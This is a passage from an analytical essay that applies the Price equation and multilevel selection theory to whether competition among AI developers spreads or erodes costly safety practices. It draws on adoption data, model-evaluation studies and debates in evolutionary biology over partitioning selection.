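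The main limit on what the market rewards is that $b$ includes only the costs that fall on the firm. If $\beta$ is 1, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm from its accidents invests half as much as one that bears all of it. A firm invests nothing to prevent harm that falls entirely on outsiders and brings no fine or loss of reputation. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The model thus supports the hopeful view for mistakes that embarrass a paying customer, but gives it little support for the practices that matter most to people outside the transaction.

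Liability can make a developer pay for harm it causes to others. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents raise $b$, and investment rises with it. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider charges higher fees. New liability for the provider increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

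The accidents of summer 2026 are a rough test of whether customers punish a developer for harming someone else. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's share of businesses fell by about 0.2 points in August, then rose by 1.1 in September. If customers held the break-in against OpenAI, the effect was small enough for a new model to outweigh it. Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own at the end of July, so customers who wanted to punish carelessness had no obvious alternative.

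### Investors and staff

Investment can make a developer grow before customer demand does, because it pays for computing power. Axios calls business adoption a key metric for investors as OpenAI and Anthropic move toward going public. Investors who follow adoption will value safety about as much as customers do, so they mostly amplify customers' choices rather than drive growth independently.

Investors also respond to politics. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, lost market value in November 2026 after the Democrats swept the elections. Kharazian attributes the loss to Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. He thought investors had overreacted, since nothing suggested that businesses would buy less from the company. By the same logic, a safety restriction that angers a government could frighten investors even if the developer loses few customers. On 27 February,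 the day the two directives came out, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) described them as a threat to growth. Anthropic had closed a large funding round shortly before.

Of the channels through which safety practices could affect growth, people inside AI companies talk most about staff. But a researcher who admires Anthropic's refusal and stays at a rival adds nothing to Anthropic's growth. Useful evidence would be the share of job offers accepted before and after 27 February, at Anthropic and at rivals recruiting the same people. Even a clear rise at Anthropic would affect the between-developer component only once the new staff had helped the company grow in revenue or usage. If researchers who care about safety leave careless companies for careful ones, the careless companies may become more careless, which counts as revision.

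### The coding explanation

The obvious rival explanation for Anthropic's growth is that Claude was good at writing code. VentureBeat traces Anthropic's business adoption to engineers and other early adopters, whose enthusiasm then spread to the rest of the market. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Such firms are unlikely to have chosen their main programming tool because of its maker's views on autonomous weapons.

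The timing also favors this explanation. In April 2025, about 32% of businesses paid OpenAI and fewer than 8% paid Anthropic, which had promoted itself as the safety-minded developer for years. That reputation was much the same before and after Anthropic's sales took off, so it can't explain the growth by itself. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, and its share kept rising.

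Capability does not fully explain which models businesses buy either. In July, Ramp's economists considered Anthropic's Fable 5 the most capable model on the market, but in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Price evidently matters a great deal, and a developer could lose customers just because a safety practice makes its model slower or more expensive to run.

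SpaceXAI's growth suggests that changes in market share may have little to do with safety. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, a growth factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.03 for Anthropic and 1.00 for OpenAI. Kharazian attributes this growth to SpaceXAI's coding product, a popular consumer agent and a large supply of computing power. But its initial share was so small that even this growth would have a limited effect on the covariance across developers.

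However, capability and safety may not be separate causes of growth. If researchers join Anthropic because of its caution and then make Claude better at code, safety produces growth partly through capability, and an analyst who compared only equally capable developers would miss that effect. Causation may also run the other way. A developer with a strong product can afford to turn down a contract worth at most 1% of its annual revenue, so commercial success may have made the refusal possible.

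A randomized trial could measure how customers react to a particular safeguard. A developer would give some customers a model with the safeguard and others the same model without it, at the same price, and compare their spending over several months. Any performance lost to the safeguard would count as part of its effect. The trial would have to use a safeguard that the developer could responsibly switch off. It couldn't measure the value of a good reputation, because both groups would be buying from the same company.

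To measure the effect of reputation, an analyst would need a safety decision that became public while models and prices stayed the same, and customers who differed in how much they depended on a particular model. Engineering teams may stay with the best coding model whatever its developer does. Customer-support teams, whose share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, can often use any of several cheap, fast models. If buyers reward safety, the safer developer should gain most among teams like these. If it gains only among engineers, the quality of its coding models is the better explanation. Ramp began publishing spending by department in November 2026, and an analyst could start with the decisions of 27 February and 28 September, because neither changed a model that business customers were already using.

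## How variance between developers sets the balance

If every developer had the same safety record, customers who rewarded safety would speed up all developers' growth equally, without raising average safety. This reward can outweigh declines in safety within developers only if their records differ enough. For a simple growth rule, the Price equation shows exactly how much they must differ.

### The condition

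The growth rule in the 80/20 example has a benefit, $b$, of 0.5 and a cost, $c$, of 0.1. In general form it is

$$w = 1 + bZ - cz$$

where $z$ is again the unit's own trait and $Z$ its developer's covered share. Averaging over a developer's units gives $W = 1 + (b-c)Z$, because the developer pays the cost on a share $Z$ of its units. The covariance between $W$ and $Z$ is therefore $(b-c)$ times the variance of $Z$ across developers, $V_B$. Inside a developer, every unit receives the same $bZ$ and only the cost sets units apart, so the covariance there is $-c$ times the variance among the developer's units. Call the average of those inside variances $V_W$. If no unit revises its practice,

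$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = (b-c)V_B - cV_W = bV_B - c(V_B+V_W)$$

The sum $V_B+V_W$ is the total variance, $V$. The between-developer variance share, $F$, is $V_B/V$, the fraction of all variation in the practice that lies between developers. Substituting it gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = bV\left(F-\frac{c}{b}\right)$$

Coverage rises only if $F$ is greater than $c/b$. With a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. The table compares the 80/20 example with a pair of developers that cover 60% and 40% of their usage.

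| Covered shares | $V_B$ | $V_W$ | $F$ | Between developers | Selection within developers | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | +3.0 points | −1.3 points | +1.7 points |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 | +0.3 points | −2.0 points | −1.7 points |

Both pairs start with average coverage of 50%, and customers reward safety equally in both. In the 60/40 case, the safer developer grows by 24% and the other by 16%, but this difference is too small to offset the loss of coverage inside the two companies. Average coverage would hold steady in this case only if the benefit were 25 times the cost. With the original benefit and cost, two developers of equal size that average 50% coverage have to be about 45 percentage points apart for the average to hold steady.

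More intuitively, $F$ is how much higher coverage is, on average, at the developers of covered units than at those of uncovered units. In the 80/20 case, the average covered unit belongs to a developer with 68% coverage, because most covered units are in A, and the average uncovered unit belongs to one with 32%, so $F$ is 0.36. Compared with an uncovered unit, a covered unit therefore gains an average of $0.36b$ from its developer's higher coverage and loses $c$ by carrying the check. Hamilton's rule in biology has the same form, with the relatedness between an altruist and those it helps in place of $F$.

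$F$ determines the direction of the change, and the total variance scales its size. If a practice covers 5% of the industry, all of it at one fully covered developer, $F$ is 1, but coverage rises by only 1.9 percentage points in a period. At 50% coverage, with the same $F$, it rises by 8.3 points.

$F$ also changes as developers grow. In the 80/20 example, A's growing share of usage lowers $F$ from 0.36 to 0.22 after seven periods and 0.19 after eight, which is why coverage peaks at that point.

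The condition assumes that the benefit and cost are the same for every developer and that the benefit rises in proportion to coverage. It also accounts only for selection, not revision.

### Altruism in human groups

Biologists use the same condition in a different arrangement. $F$ exceeds $c/b$ exactly when

$$\frac{F}{1-F} > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

The left side is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them, and the right side is the disadvantage within a group divided by the advantage between groups. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, estimated that early human groups probably differed enough genetically to meet a condition of this kind, given how lethal the competition between them was. Most biologists had thought that the groups were too alike genetically for altruism to spread through such competition. Bowles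 measured the differences with $F_{ST}$, a standard measure of genetic differences between groups that corresponds to $F$, and based his values on data from foragers.

He also considered reproductive leveling crucial, meaning customs such as monogamy and sharing food outside the family that narrow the differences in reproductive success within a group. These customs make altruism less of a disadvantage inside the group, so it can evolve with smaller differences between groups.

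A company can do something similar. Suppose managers compensate the products that carry a safety check, for example with computing power taken from the whole company, so that all products share half of the growth lost to the check equally. The company's overall growth stays the same, but a covered product now loses only 0.05 relative to an uncovered one, and the threshold for $F$ drops from 0.2 to 0.11. In the 60/40 case, where $F$ is only 0.04, managers would have to spread more than five-sixths of that loss across the company before coverage rose.

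People who join a new group can adopt its customs but can't change their genes, so genes are a poor model for company practices in this respect. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) used the Price equation to compare genetic and cultural inheritance, and found much greater scope for selection between groups on culture than on genes. In a passage quoted in *Prosociality in large human groups more* (Bownds 2009), they describe successful groups that absorb failed ones. The newcomers mix the gene pools, which keeps genetic differences between neighboring groups very small, but cultural differences survive if the newcomers conform to local customs. An engineer who leaves a careless developer for a careful one may likewise adopt the new employer's rules within weeks.

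This makes it plausible that developers could differ enough in their practices even though staff move between them, but it doesn't provide an estimate of $F$ for the AI industry.

### How far AI models cluster by developer

The closest published evidence is about how models behave. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from experimental economics, ten of which measured cooperation. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score and helps the other player, much like a safety practice that puts a developer at a disadvantage but benefits others.

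Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation. Yet rates also varied within developers, from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's six.

A safety test run a year earlier gave very different results. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models from ten developers with prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. The prompts covered ten policies, on subjects from self-harm to impersonation, and the analysis used 226 of the prompts. An AI rater judged the answers and agreed with a human rater on 93% of a sample. Averaged over the policies, Anthropic's two models gave safe answers 86.2% and 86.0% of the time, and Mistral's two did so 70.3% and 69.7% of the time. OpenAI's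 three models were within 2.4 percentage points of each other.

Neither study reports $F$, but simple arithmetic on their tables of scores gives it. The calculation counts each model once, whatever its usage.

| Scores | Models | $F$ | Average $F$ if models were grouped at random | Benefit needed for the practice to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, Affonso | 25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.5 times the cost |
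| Cooperation without Anthropic, Affonso | 19 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 9 times the cost |
| Safe answers, Contreras | 20 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.05 times the cost |

The comparison with random groups is necessary because small groups differ by chance, and a developer with a single model has no variance inside it. In a single period, chance differences count in the Price equation like any others. But growth can keep offsetting the losses only if the same developers stay ahead, and there is no reason to expect that if they are ahead by chance.

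For cooperation, 60% of the variance is within developers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the developer is the dominant predictor. With Anthropic's models excluded, models from the same developer are no more alike than models picked at random. Affonso found the same pattern in the text that models produced while deciding on a move. On average, the wording of models from different developers was 1.33 times as far apart as that of models from the same developer. With Anthropic's models excluded, the ratio was 1.0, indicating no clustering by developer.

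Some of the variance within developers comes from the design of the test. Affonso's frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played against each other. Most of the models reciprocate, so they cooperate less against opponents that defect. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. This probably explains part of the gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's frontier models and its Haiku models.

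Model age explains more of the variance within developers, because comparing old and new models together includes changes between releases in that variance. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. These changes also show that a developer's position can reverse within a few releases, before customers have had much time to reward it.

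Contreras tested mostly models on sale at the same time, with no more than three from any developer. Developers also deliberately train for the trait Contreras tested, whereas Affonso thinks nobody designed the cooperation rates he measured. A high $F$ makes sense for a trait that a company sets by policy for all its models. This favors the hopeful view, but the evidence is one snapshot from mid-2025, taken by a company that sells such evaluations. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons.

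### Lab signatures

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) looked directly for lasting differences between developers. Models read short scenarios and filled in blanks from a list of options. One blank measured a tendency such as sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others were decoys to hide the purpose of the test. An early version of the paper reported intraclass correlations, the share of variance in the answers associated with the developer. These ranged from 0.005 for treating people as mere resources to 0.040 for defensiveness about AI consciousness, and all were statistically significant.

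Such small figures understate $F$, because their denominator includes differences between questions and $F$ leaves those out. For sycophancy toward users who claim authority, the developer accounted for 0.027 of the variance, the question for 0.412 and everything else for 0.561. That last share combines differences between models of the same developer with variation from one answer to the next, which $F$ also leaves out. If all of it came from differences between models, $F$ would be about 0.05. Otherwise $F$ could be anywhere above that.

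The revised version covers 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions. On 14 of them, one end of the scale is a clear failing, such as giving in to a user's false belief. Developers ranked in a fairly consistent order on these 14, and Anthropic was first or second on 13. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.527 ($p = 6 \times 10^{-6}$). Developers did not rank in a consistent order on dimensions that measured a political or moral leaning with no right answer.

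Developers can rank in a consistent order even if $F$ is small, because one developer could do slightly better than another on every dimension while its own models differed widely. Bosnjakovic finds that variation between models of the same developer is comparable to variation between developers. If the two variances were equal, $F$ would be 0.5. Meta's low position depends heavily on a single small model, so usage weights could change it considerably.

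Newer generations scored better on the failings than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons, but the developers stayed in the same order. This fits the hopeful view better than the reversals in cooperation do, because it suggests that a developer can keep its lead in safety while all developers improve.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English for *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. Anthropic's models were again unusually alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its cheaper Flash-Lite version had clearly different ones. The developer alone did not explain the profiles.

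None of these figures measures $F$ for a costly safety practice. Cooperation in a game and answers to a questionnaire are dispositions of a model, which need not cost its developer anything. Resisting sycophancy may even make a model more useful to a business. Many costly practices, such as a filter on a chatbot, a month of testing before release or a limit on military use, are also not part of the model and would not appear in any of the scores.

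How models are weighted matters just as much. A little-used model has the same weight in these studies as a flagship that handles most of its developer's traffic. If models were weighted by usage, and nearly all of each developer's usage ran on one model, the variance within developers would almost disappear and $F$ would approach 1, however much the minor models differed from the main one.

For a company-wide practice such as a promise to pause, $F$ is 1 if developers differ at all, so selection spreads the practice whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The danger is that all developers drop the promise and so no longer differ.

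### Staff, imitation and suppliers

Staff changing employers can lower or raise $F$, depending on who moves. Suppose the units in the 80/20 example are teams that keep their habits when they change employer. If A and B exchange ten randomly chosen teams each, A's coverage falls to 74%, B's rises to 26%, and $F$ drops from 0.36 to 0.23. Exchanging about 13 teams each would take $F$ below the threshold of 0.2.

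But people who care about safety may prefer to work with others who do. If ten careful teams move from B to A and ten careless ones move from A to B, A ends up with 90% coverage and B with 10%. $F$ rises to 0.64, although as many teams moved as in the random exchange and the industry average is still 50%. If newcomers instead adopt the habits of their new employer, as in the groups that Bell and his co-authors describe, $F$ changes little.

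Imitation usually makes developers more alike. If B closes half the gap by raising its coverage from 20% to 50%, the average rises to 65% and $F$ falls to 0.10. If A closes half the gap by cutting its coverage to 50%, the average falls to 35%, but $F$ is again 0.10. A fall in $F$ is therefore consistent with either a race to the top or a race to the bottom. In both cases $F$ ends up below the threshold, so selection then reduces coverage unless developers keep raising it.

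Shared suppliers have a similar effect. Contreras reached 14 of his 20 models, from seven developers, through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Such a platform could add its own safeguard to every model it hosts. In the 80/20 example, if half of each developer's uncovered usage ran on a platform that switched on the check, A would reach 90% and B 60%. Average coverage would rise to 75%, and $F$ would fall to 0.12. A platform that dropped a safeguard could lower coverage at several developers just as quickly.

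### Entry and mergers

A new developer can raise $F$ by being unusually careful or unusually careless. Suppose a third developer enters the 80/20 market with 50 units of usage and no coverage. The industry average drops from 50% to 40%, and $F$ rises to 0.47. In the next period, selection recovers 2.8 of the ten percentage points lost. An entrant with 50% coverage would leave the average unchanged and lower $F$ to 0.29.

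A merger turns differences between developers into differences within one developer. If A buys B and leaves every product unchanged, average coverage is still 50%, but $F$ is zero. Covered and uncovered products now share a single reputation, so customers can no longer favor the safer company. Coverage falls by 2.1 points in the next period, whereas it would have risen by 1.7 if A and B had stayed separate.

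The result is better if A imposes its own practices on what it buys, as when a successful group absorbs a failed one and the newcomers conform. Coverage would then jump to 80%, as it would if B had copied A. This would count as revision in the Price equation, even if A could afford the purchase only because its safety record had helped it grow. A careless buyer could just as easily impose its practices on a careful company.

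### A common rule

A binding law can raise average safety while weakening selection for it. Suppose a law requires every developer in the 80/20 example to cover at least 60% of its usage. B must go from 20% to 60%, which raises the average from 50% to 70%. $F$ falls to 0.05, and the between-developer component falls from 0.036 to 0.004.

Selection alone would now reduce coverage, because $F$ is below the threshold. B's coverage would fall to 58.1% by the end of the period, and B would have to add the check to more of its usage to comply with the law. After that correction, industry coverage ends the period at 69.7%, compared with 51.7% without the law. The between-developer component shrinks by almost nine-tenths, so an analyst who looked only at that component might conclude that the law had harmed safety.

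A law that binds only some developers can raise $F$ instead. Suppose A's home country requires full coverage and B's requires nothing. A then covers all of its usage and B still covers 20%, so $F$ rises to 0.67. If customers reward A's record, as the growth rule assumes, A gains share and average coverage grows. If they don't, A alone bears the cost of complying and B gains share.

A law that required full coverage everywhere would remove all variance in the practice, so both selection terms would be zero. Coverage would then depend on enforcement rather than on whether customers reward safety.

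## Whether the two components measure causes

The Price equation gives a positive between-developer component whenever developers with more of a safety practice grow faster, whatever the reason. The condition on $F$ relied on a stronger assumption, that the growth rule is causal and a developer's record makes its products grow. In practice, an analyst sees only how fast products grew and which ones carried the check. Biologists and philosophers have long argued over whether we can learn what selection at each level caused by partitioning such data.

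### Contextual analysis

The main rival to Price's partition is contextual analysis, a method from the social sciences that Heisler and Damuth brought into the debate about levels of selection in 1987. It is a regression of each unit's growth on the unit's own trait and on its developer's average:

$$w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 Z + e$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of the unit's own trait with the developer's average held fixed, $\beta_2$ is the effect of the developer's average with the unit's trait held fixed, and $e$ is the residual.

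In the 80/20 example, simple comparisons give the coefficients. Inside either developer, a covered unit grows by 0.1 less than an uncovered one, so $\beta_1$ is −0.1. A covered unit grows by a factor of 1.3 in A and 1.0 in B. Dividing that difference of 0.3 by the 0.6 difference in coverage gives a $\beta_2$ of 0.5. Substituting the regression into the short form of Price's equation gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \beta_2 V_B + \beta_1 V = 0.045 - 0.025 = +0.020$$

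The total is the same as in Price's partition, but the parts differ. The table also shows two cases where one method is misleading.

| Growth rule | Price: between developers | Price: within developers | Contextual: developer's average | Contextual: unit's own trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (benefit 0.5, cost 0.1) | +0.036 | −0.016 | +0.045 | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Developer's record has no effect | −0.009 | −0.016 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
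| Developers grow equally | 0 | −0.016 | +0.009 | −0.025 | −0.016 |

The two methods' results always differ by 0.009 here, which is the reduction in growth from the check times the variance between developers. The check slows A's total growth more than B's because A has more covered units. Price's partition includes this difference in the between-developer component, while contextual analysis attributes the whole reduction to the units' own trait.

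Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, compared three ways of dividing selection between levels and found none wholly satisfactory. One implied that group selection can occur even when an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait. The other two implied that it can occur even when all groups have the same fitness.

### A record that nobody notices

The first counterexample is a problem for Price's partition. If customers ignore developers' records, a covered unit grows equally slowly at every developer, yet the between-developer component is −0.009. A shrinks more than B only because it has more of these slow units. Part of the loss that the pessimists would blame on competition between companies is therefore a side effect of slow growth in individual products.

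The between-developer component can also be misleadingly positive. Suppose customers like the check itself, so covered units grow by 0.1 more than uncovered ones, but don't care who makes the product. The between-developer component is then +0.009. A appears to benefit from being a safe company, but it has only sold more of a popular product. Biologists use the example of a herd of fast deer, which does better than a herd of slow deer even if each animal's survival depends only on its own speed.

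One way to fix Price's partition is to apply it only to groups whose members affect each other's fitness. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that an arbitrarily small effect can then turn zero group selection into strong group selection. In the example, if customers gave a developer's record a weight of 0.001, A and B would count as real groups, and the between-developer component would change from zero to almost −0.009.

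Contextual analysis correctly shows no effect of the developer's record in these cases. But it can't be used when all of a developer's units are alike. If A covered everything and B nothing, a unit's own trait and its developer's average would be the same number, and no regression could separate their effects. Shelton and Michod had this problem with models of algae, in which they assumed that the cells in each colony were identical. A promise to pause development also applies to all of a developer's units, so contextual analysis can't show whether customers respond to it as a feature of the product or as part of the company's record.

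### Developers that grow equally

Contextual analysis goes wrong when each developer's growth is fixed. Suppose growth is measured in computing power and each developer receives a fixed share of the industry's supply. The check still puts covered units at a disadvantage when a developer divides up its share. In A, covered units grow by a factor of 0.98 and uncovered units by 1.08. In B, the factors are 0.92 and 1.02. Both developers end with the 100 units they started with.

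In this case, which biologists call soft selection, neither developer gains on the other, and Price's partition correctly gives a between-developer component of zero. Contextual analysis gives an effect of +0.009 because a covered unit does better in A than in B. But it does better there because most of its competitors for A's computing power also carry the check.

A and B could show the same equal growth without fixed shares if customers rewarded a developer's record just enough to offset the cost of the check. The +0.009 would then measure a real benefit of A's good record, which Price's zero would not show.

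The dispute is partly about what "group selection" means. Shelton and Michod describe two incompatible meanings, one in which the kind of group affects its members' fitness and one in which groups differ in fitness. For AI developers, the corresponding questions are whether a company's safety record affects the growth of its products and whether safer companies grow faster, and these can have different answers.

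### Two causal models for the same figures

*Identifying causes of social evolution* (Thies and Watson, 2019) argues that contextual analysis and Price's partition also make different assumptions about causes. In its hypothetical example, a chick that begs loudly gets more worms, but loud begging also makes it more likely that a cat will find the nest and eat all the chicks. Contextual analysis assumes that each chick's food depends only on its own begging, so a loud nest gets more worms in total, whereas Price's partition assumes that begging affects only how the chicks divide a given number of worms.

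For AI products, the corresponding question is where customers go when a safety check annoys them. If they move to a rival company, the developer loses their business, as contextual analysis assumes. If they move to an unchecked product from the same company, the check only redistributes business inside it, as Price's partition assumes. The original growth rule fits both accounts, because it can be written in two ways:

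$$w = 1 + 0.5Z - 0.1z = 1 + 0.4Z - 0.1(z - Z)$$

In the second version, a good record is worth only 0.4, and the developer's other units gain what its covered units lose. No amount of data on growth and coverage under this rule can show which version is right.

Thies and Watson propose an experiment that could. The researcher blocks the effect that the group has on all its members and checks whether fitness still depends on the group's average trait. For AI products, a platform could sell A's and B's units without naming the developer, so that customers couldn't respond to its record. The two accounts then predict different growth factors:

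| | Covered in A | Uncovered in A | Covered in B | Uncovered in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer named | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Developer hidden, annoyed customers go to rivals | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Developer hidden, annoyed customers stay with the company | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

Real customers would probably do some of each. Thies and Watson accept that a given case may fit neither method, and that such an experiment may not be feasible.

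### Which changes the terms predict

A term in a partition is useful if it predicts what would happen after a change that someone might make. This is the test that Clarke (2014), in *Multi-Level Selection and the Explanatory Value of Mathematical Decompositions*, applies to Price's partition. If annoyed customers go to rivals, each term in the 80/20 example passes the test for a different change:

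| Change | New total | Difference from +0.020 | Matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check no longer slows a product | +0.045 | +0.025 | Contextual: unit's own trait |
| Each developer makes all its units grow equally | +0.036 | +0.016 | Price: within developers |
| Customers stop noticing developers' records | −0.025 | −0.045 | Contextual: developer's average |
| Both developers must grow equally | −0.016 | −0.036 | Price: between developers |

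(Each matching term has the opposite sign from the difference, since the change removes its effect.)

Clarke argues that Price's within-group term is informative mainly when members share a resource and one member's use leaves less for the others. Computing power is such a resource. A manager can divide it differently without changing the company's total, and the term measures the effect that equal growth inside the company would have. A good reputation is different because one product can benefit from it without leaving less for the others.

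He doubts that the between-group term measures the effect of any interesting change, outside special cases. Fixed shares of computing power would be an exception in this example, but only if each developer spread the gain or loss evenly over its units. For most policies, a regulator can't treat the between-developer component as the policy's effect.

### Whether levels can conflict

Bourrat questions whether selection at one level can oppose selection at another. A group consists of its members, so its average trait can't change unless theirs do. He argues that selection at two levels therefore can't be independent in the strong sense that "conflict" suggests. He then tests whether the usual methods allow a weaker independence, in which the strength of selection can change at one level without changing at the other.

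Bourrat's test uses two groups of two individuals, with trait values 1 and 2 in the first group and 2 and 3 in the second. Each individual has as many offspring as its trait value. In Price's partition, the strength of selection, meaning the slope of relative fitness on the trait, is 0.5 both within each group and between them. Bourrat then lowers one trait value in the second group from 2 to 1 without changing the number of offspring. Selection within that group weakens to 0.25, but selection between groups doubles to 1. Contextual analysis fails a similar test, in which the individual effect falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the group effect rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

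Bourrat's alternative divides each individual's trait into the value it would have in isolation and the part that comes from being in the group. Suppose 20 units in each developer would have the check even as independent products, perhaps because their customers require it, and A's company policy adds it to 60 more of A's units. The checks that products would have had anyway then contribute −0.010 to the change in average coverage, and A's policy contributes +0.030, for the same total of +0.020. This version passes Bourrat's test.

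It is hard to find out how a product would have done on its own. Shelton and Michod use a related method that compares an individual's fitness in a group with the fitness it would have alone, but Bourrat finds that dividing fitness this way fails his test. The method would also be hard to apply to reputation. An independent product would have its own record, either fully covered or not covered at all, so its growth would not show how it would do without any record.

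### Van Veelen's objection

The economist Matthijs van Veelen makes a more basic objection in *The problem with the price equation* (2020), where he argues that the equation is so general that its terms become meaningless. They have a clear interpretation for some simple linear models, but not for data in general. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* adds that biologists who use the equation borrow regression coefficients from statistics without considering model choice or statistical significance.

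The 80/20 example shows why the choice of model matters. Suppose customers favor only developers with more than 70% coverage, instead of rewarding coverage in proportion. Each unit's growth factor is then 1.1, minus 0.1 if it carries the check, plus 0.3 if its developer is above the threshold. A's and B's units grow exactly as before, so both partitions give the same numbers. But if B raised its coverage from 20% to 50%, its growth factor would rise from 1.08 to 1.20 under the original rule but fall to 1.05 under the threshold rule, and neither partition shows which rule is correct.

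Van Veelen's remedy in *The Generalized Price Equation* is a set of Price-like equations, one for each model that could have generated the data. Every equation holds for any data, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its model is right. Researchers would choose among the equations by the usual statistical criteria. With data from only A and B, they couldn't use those criteria to distinguish the proportional rule from the threshold. A third developer with 50% coverage could help, because the two rules predict different growth for it.

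In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) replies to an earlier version of the complaint, in which van Veelen and his co-authors compared the equation to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner says this is just what a child learning the game needs to know. In his view, the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict what will happen. He also denies that it assumes a linear relationship between trait and fitness.

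Gardner is right about the totals. In the example, +0.020, +0.036 and −0.016 are correct under either rule because Price's partition is arithmetic on averages. But Gardner's reply doesn't justify reading 0.5 as the reward for a better safety record. That number depends on the proportional rule, and van Veelen's objection fully applies to it.

### Adding causal assumptions

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, agree that the equation alone does not identify causes. They would add a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The equation's terms then estimate quantities in the model, and anyone who doubts the interpretation can test the model's assumptions.

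Even dividing a change between selection and revision requires such assumptions. In the variation on the 80/20 example where A's managers switch off the check on usage that began as 10 covered units and grew to 13, average coverage falls by 3.75 percentage points. Without that decision, coverage would have risen by 1.7 points, so the decision lowered it by 5.4 points. If all units had grown at the same rate, the decision would have lowered coverage by 5.0 points, so differences in growth raised it by 1.25 points. Added together, the two effects lower coverage by 4.2 points, which is more than the actual fall. They overlap because A's managers switched off the check on units that were growing faster than average.

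This calculation assumes that the managers would have made the same decision if all units had grown equally. Okasha and Otsuka consider the corresponding assumption perfectly realistic for organisms, since an animal's number of offspring doesn't change its genes. But the assumption is often false for AI developers. On the pessimists' account, managers cut safety because a rival is growing faster, and they would have kept the check if growth rates had been equal. Competition would then have caused the whole loss, even though most of it appears in the Price equation as revision. A causal model for developers therefore needs an arrow from growth to safety decisions, which the standard biological model leaves out.

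The claim that safety affects growth also needs evidence. Okasha and Otsuka warn that a third factor, such as the capability of a developer's models, can make a trait covary with growth even if the trait didn't cause it. Contextual analysis doesn't solve this. If A's units had grown by an extra 0.3 solely because its models were better, the regression would still estimate an effect of 0.5 for the developer's coverage.

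### What a regulator may infer

A regulator who finds a between-developer component of +0.036 can conclude that usage shifted toward developers with more of the safety check, and that this shift alone raised average coverage by 3.6 percentage points. This refutes the claim that safer developers lost usage share over the period. If the total change is also positive, the shift more than offset any fall in coverage within developers.

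The regulator cannot conclude that safety caused the growth, or that a careless developer would grow faster if it became safer. Suppose a law made B raise its coverage from 20% to 80%. If customers reward developers in proportion to their coverage, B's growth factor would rise from 1.08 to 1.32. If A grew faster because its models were better, B's growth factor would fall to 1.02, because B's customers would not repay the cost of the added coverage. The law might still be worth having for the people it protects, but the regulator would have to expect B to resist it.

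The cost of the safety check can make the between-developer component negative even if no customer looks at a company's safety record, so a negative value doesn't show that customers avoid careful companies. If cost is the cause, making the check cheaper would help, while publishing developers' safety records would help only if customers responded to them. A regulator could test whether they do by first requiring publication in one part of the market, then comparing safer developers' growth there with their growth elsewhere.

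## Estimating the components from data

Economists have long split the change in an industry's average into parts, usually to learn whether productivity rises because firms improve or because more productive firms grow. They have records of sales, staff and output for thousands of firms or plants. For AI safety, the available data are public scores for about nine developers and a few revenue figures, some from unnamed sources.

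### Productivity and pollution

The standard formula comes from *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), by the economists Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan. Write $s_d$ for developer $d$'s share of the industry at the start and $Z_d$ for its average trait. The formula is then

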